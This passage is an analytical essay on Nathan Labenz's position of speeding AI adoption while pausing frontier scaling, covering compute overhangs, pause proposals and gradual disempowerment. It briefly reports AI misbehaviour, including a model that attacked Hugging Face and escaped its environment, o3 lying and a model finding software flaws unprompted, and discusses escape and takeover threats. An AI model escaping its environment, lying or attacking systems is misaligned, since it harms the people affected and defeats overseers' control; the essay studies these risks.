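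The pause he described that day was narrow. Companies could keep building data centres and running their models, and people could keep using AI at work. Developers would stop the specific dangerous activity but still release minor updates, and society would spend about a year benefiting from what it already had. Much of his alarm that week was about training large groups of agents with reinforcement learning, so his concern had shifted from model size towards training methods. He also wanted any commitment to have an end date, which he had not asked for in 2023.

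His co-host, Prakash Narayanan, thought it was too late to pause because investors had already paid for expansion until 2028 and the economy depended on it. He also asked how anyone would persuade Elon Musk to stop. Labenz proposed starting with OpenAI and Anthropic, since they had promised to act responsibly when it mattered. That justifies holding those two companies to their word but doesn't explain why Musk would join them.

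On 31 August, Anthropic called on the AI industry to agree as soon as possible on a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Labenz had not seen this when he made his remark about a pause that same morning, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He also asked Anthropic to show solidarity with OpenAI, which had paused its largest reinforcement learning runs. Anthropic's appeal did not specify how long a slowdown should last or commit anyone to one, so it did not solve the problem Narayanan had raised.

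## Can adoption be hastened without hastening the scaling?

Adoption probably can't be hastened much without hastening scaling, unless something limits training. People who use AI pay the companies that train it, give them data and create demand for chips, and the companies can use all of this to train larger models. A limit on training would break most of these links between adoption and scaling, but chips would accumulate during the pause and make its end dangerous. Even a successful pause would not settle which AI counts as "today's", or whether people can come to depend on it without losing influence over their institutions.

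### Adoption pays for scaling

Labenz told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's revenue had grown from $25 million or $30 million in 2022 to a yearly rate of about $1.5 billion in late 2023. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train, which is more than three times the 2022 revenue but less than one month's revenue at the late 2023 rate.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue had passed a rate of $20 billion a year, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, who wrote that revenue and computing power had each grown roughly tenfold in two years. Investors supply even more. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #162*, an issue of his newsletter, that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in 2026, about six times that yearly revenue. Customers' payments alone would not finance scaling this fast, but investors contribute this much partly because OpenAI already has so many paying customers.

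Users can also make the models better. On The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026, Mowshowitz blamed Google's fall from the top tier partly on how unpleasant people found its Gemini model. Google lacked the users its rivals had, so it got less feedback and data, and fell further behind.

Commercial success also makes it harder for anyone inside a company to slow down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees were about to be able to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $90 billion. Labenz thought this gave them a reason to keep the company intact. He also hoped these employees would act as the last check on dangerous training. He pointed out that they could easily find other work, which makes objecting less risky for them, but their shares still gain value when more people adopt OpenAI's products.

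Some kinds of adoption contribute much less to scaling. A clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. Money spent on a specialised legal model can fund expert feedback and testing instead of a larger general model. Self-driving taxis also seem to contribute little, although Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models.

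In the 2024 interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Labenz suggested that companies use their chips to deliver existing models to people instead of training a model ten or a hundred times larger. He also wanted a "universal basic intelligence", or some access to good AI for everybody, and he praised OpenAI for making GPT-4o free. But he suspected that OpenAI could afford to give it away because it had a stronger model coming that people would pay for. If so, the free model depended on the scaling he wanted to pause.

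A binding limit on training would stop companies from spending extra revenue on larger training runs and give them more reason to spend it on serving customers. Unless there is such a limit, a successful campaign for adoption helps pay for the next model, which is a serious objection to government subsidies for AI use. The objection matters much less for Labenz's advocacy as an individual podcaster, since OpenAI's revenue had already grown at least fiftyfold by the time he used the label on 80,000 Hours.

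### Chips would pile up during a pause

A compute overhang is a stock of chips and data that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used it. Labenz called the problem "very real" in 2023 and used it to defend OpenAI's early releases. But he applied the word "overhang" to two situations. The first was in late 2022, when OpenAI had finished GPT-4 and the public had seen nothing like it. Releasing models closed that gap. The second is a stock of chips and data that nobody has yet used to train a stronger model. Releasing an existing model does not reduce that stock, and a pause lets it grow.

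Suppose the largest training run would have grown fourfold a year, and that companies kept buying chips at the same pace during a two-year pause. The first run afterwards could be 4 × 4 = 16 times larger than the last one before it. Algorithms would improve as well. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, each operation would achieve as much as eight did before:

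Two-year pause: 16 × 8 = 128 times the effective compute

One-year pause: 4 × 2.8 = about 11 times

A two-year pause could therefore end in a single jump slightly larger than the hundredfold one Labenz argued against in his 2023 essay. Without a pause, developers would reach the same point after two years, but people would have used the models in between. The pause would allow two years of safety research, but people would miss that experience, which Labenz considers valuable.

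The jump might be smaller in practice. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not train with them, and researchers might improve algorithms more slowly without large runs to learn from. If the stock of chips only doubled each year, the two-year figure would fall from 128 to 32. But the wider adoption Labenz favours would tend to make the jump larger, because more people using AI means more chips to run it. His proposal of September 2026 would also have let companies keep building data centres.

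These chips would mostly be busy during a pause, because demand from AI is strong enough to bid up the price of computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on why computing might become ten or more times as expensive. On the day the pause ended, a company could switch this overhang of chips from serving customers to training.

A limit on the number of chips would remove the factor of 16 and leave the factor of 8. But it would also ration the computing that people need to use AI, so it would slow the adoption that Labenz wants. A limit on the size of each new training run would suit him better. For example, regulators could allow the first run after the pause to be twice as large as the last one before it, however many chips the company owned. This would work only while companies obeyed. They would still have the chips, so a pause that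 collapsed could be much more dangerous than one that ended by agreement.

Slowing down avoids some of this because developers keep training and releasing models. Mowshowitz told Labenz that he would restrict the resources going into frontier training, and tighten the restriction as AI sped up research. Labenz suggested something similar, a "pacing", in September 2026.

### "Today's AI" keeps changing

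Labenz's case for adoption in 2023 relied on GPT-4 being too weak to do much harm. In 2024 he came closer to giving a test for when that stage would end. He imagined a GPT-5 that could complete a day's work with little help and beat experts in many fields. He would still have placed it in the sweet spot if it could not design new bioweapons, take over cloud computing or escape its own environment.

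The model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 failed the last of these conditions, although lax precautions made its escape easier than Labenz probably had in mind. So by his 2024 test, the most capable models have left the sweet spot. Some of the warning signs he listed in 2023 have also appeared. For example, o3 lied, and GPT-6 Astra found software flaws unprompted.

Models can also work alone for much longer. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes about half the time. *AI #157*, an early 2026 issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, gives 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but warns that the result is very noisy. It puts the doubling time at three to four months at most. At that rate, a pause that started a year later would freeze AI at a level where it could handle tasks at least eight times as long.

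Someone who supports adopting "today's AI" could mean AI at about the level of GPT-4, or whatever companies are currently selling. Labenz's examples of legal advice and benefits screening need only GPT-4-level AI. But in September 2026 he wanted people to spend a year benefiting from the models they had by then, which were far stronger. If adoption always covers the newest release, each round of scaling produces another model to adopt, and the sweet-spot condition no longer sets a limit.

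AI companies also use their current models to build new ones. Labenz raised the example of OpenAI with Mowshowitz. The company had cut its prices, apparently after its GPT-5.6 Sol model improved the software that runs its models. Labenz wanted AI to become cheaper so that more people could use it, but this was also a case of AI improving AI, which both men feared could run out of control. He wondered whether he ought to ban such self-improvement, but admitted that he could not define it precisely enough to write a rule. Mowshowitz would mostly allow work that makes models cheaper to run.

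Adoption can be selective, however. Anthropic blocks most biology requests to its strongest models, even though Mowshowitz guesses that at least 99% of them are legitimate. He defends the policy because biologists can use an older model, and a researcher who is always six months behind loses at most six months of progress. Under such a policy, a law firm could use a new model freely while a virologist could not. Labenz can therefore support adoption without approving every use of every model. This approach requires filters that work, though, and a company cannot enforce them once people have downloaded its model.

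### Whether wide use weakens human control

People might also lose control without any model escaping. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and Labenz's live show discussed Duvenaud's work in *AI:AM #4* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026). The paper observes that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Replacing one person with a cheaper AI makes sense for each employer, and an employer who refuses may lose to competitors who don't. After enough replacements, institutions need people much less and have less reason to look after them.

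Every AI in this story could do exactly what its owner wants. Mowshowitz made a similar point to Labenz in August 2026. If there is a 95% chance that developers can make AI do what they intend, he said, the chance of catastrophe is at least 5% and could be much higher, because people might still lose out to obedient AIs competing on behalf of others. One powerful authority could reserve some decisions for humans, but somebody would have to hold that power. Mowshowitz found that prospect terrifying, along with the alternative of having no such authority and no way to stop the competition.

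A pause would not fully prevent this, because companies can replace a great many people with the AI they already have. In a February 2026 interview rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said AI was "reasonably close" to being able to do most of the cognitive work in the economy, so he cannot respond that today's models are too weak to have this effect.

His better answer is to point to the kind of adoption he recommends. A person who could not afford a lawyer gains some power from AI advice, and nobody loses a job when software reads a case file that would otherwise go unread. But many businesses will adopt AI to cut their wage bills, and the phrase "adoption accelerationist" covers them too. Labenz has suggested a rule that a doctor must approve every treatment. This would keep a person in charge, and because it would apply to all clinics, it would not put careful ones at a disadvantage.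 A pause would also help, because people would keep the jobs that existing AI cannot do. The disempowerment argument therefore favours pausing and counts against hurrying every kind of adoption.

### What accelerationists say

No accelerationist or pause advocate seems to have criticised the label itself. Hastings Woodhouse asked Labenz about it in 2024, and Narayanan answered Labenz the same day he brought it up again in 2026. Both doubted that a pause would work, but neither objected to combining one with faster adoption.

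The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), who go by Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, argued with Labenz in person eight months before his first known use of the phrase "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, a March 2023 episode of the podcast Moment of Zen, covered topics including the hidden downsides of emphasising dangers and the "unpriced opportunity cost of upside". The latter means that people count the harm AI might do but forget the good they give up by holding it back.

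The investor Marc Andreessen made the point more fiercely in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people was a form of murder. He was not addressing Labenz, but Wiblin said in his introduction to the second half of their 80,000 Hours interview that they had wondered whether the essay's belligerent tone might backfire and lead to worse regulation.

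Andreessen is right that delay can lead to deaths, but the number is limited. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8 billion alive. Even if a one-year pause somehow caused all of those deaths, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would need the pause to remove about a thirteenth of the risk. Anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that a pause would not reduce it, should agree with Andreessen. Labenz can add that his pause would leave existing AI in use, so the only additional deaths would be among people a stronger model would have saved.

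Accelerationists also fear that regulation will spread. The e/acc founders discussed with Labenz whether society would botch AI as it had botched nuclear power. US companies began almost no new reactors for three decades after the late 1970s, and many technologists blame regulation. Labenz wants a limit that affects only a few companies and has an end date, which partly addresses this fear. But officials worried about frontier AI can evidently restrict models that already exist, as the US government did in 2026 when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before reinstating them.

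Mowshowitz thinks the two sides often talk past each other. He asked Labenz to imagine being offered, in 2020, a much lower risk of disaster in return for using only AI three months behind the best. People would get nearly the same benefits three months later. The delay would be a great loss only if AI were improving extremely fast, and that would be more reason for caution. This is a good argument for a short, fixed delay, but it does not address the accelerationists' fear that a short delay will become a long one. Mowshowitz said he would worry about that too.

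Some optimists now accept some form of slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in August 2026 that things would probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence". He also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, along with about 1,300 AI company employees. But the temporary slowdown he had in mind would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Labenz's idea of spending a year on existing models is much stricter.

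### What pause advocates say

In March 2023, before Labenz named his position, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that came close to it. The signatories wanted developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They hoped for an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems and society would have time to adapt. They did not ask anyone to speed up adoption, and their pause was shorter than the couple of years Labenz suggested that November.

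Other campaigners leave room for today's AI. PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories accepted that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity. Neither group was responding to Labenz, but he could support much of what they propose and still favour faster adoption.

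Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of anyone who has more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient. These measures would deal with the overhang far more thoroughly than anything Labenz has proposed. But companies need vastly more than eight chips to serve the public, so adoption on the scale Labenz wants would have to happen under constant inspection.

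Some people worried about AI oppose even drawing attention to what it can do. According to Labenz, the tester who reported him to OpenAI in 2022 feared that spreading news of such a powerful model would speed up the race. Wiblin had similar doubts about releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4, because they attracted investors and scientists to the field, but he later changed his mind. Labenz disagreed with the tester for the same reason he came to defend early release.

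In *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira argued for restricting an existing model while he was a guist on Labenz's live show in 2026. Labenz might accept this ban under his sweet-spot condition, but Shapira's argument shows how support for a pause can conflict with the wish to spread whatever AI already exists.

Mowshowitz is the closest to Labenz in outlook. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, recorded in 2023, he said he paid for GPT-4 and that AI had made him much more productive at coding. By then he had expected for more than a decade that AI would turn out badly by default. By 2026 he was using a model to check his posts for mistakes, and he told Labenz that the best models already available would transform the economy if they spread through it. He wanted lower prices and more computing for everyday uses, and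 saw little need to push the frontier much further.

Labenz told Mowshowitz that he sounded like a pauser and asked when he would call for a global pause. Mowshowitz said he would support actively slowing the leading companies if AI was about to take over most AI research, or if it created a biological or cyber threat that people could not counter in time. He preferred the term "pacing" because "pause" suggested a year without progress. He thought AI might advance more in the following year than in the previous one, even with aggressive pacing.
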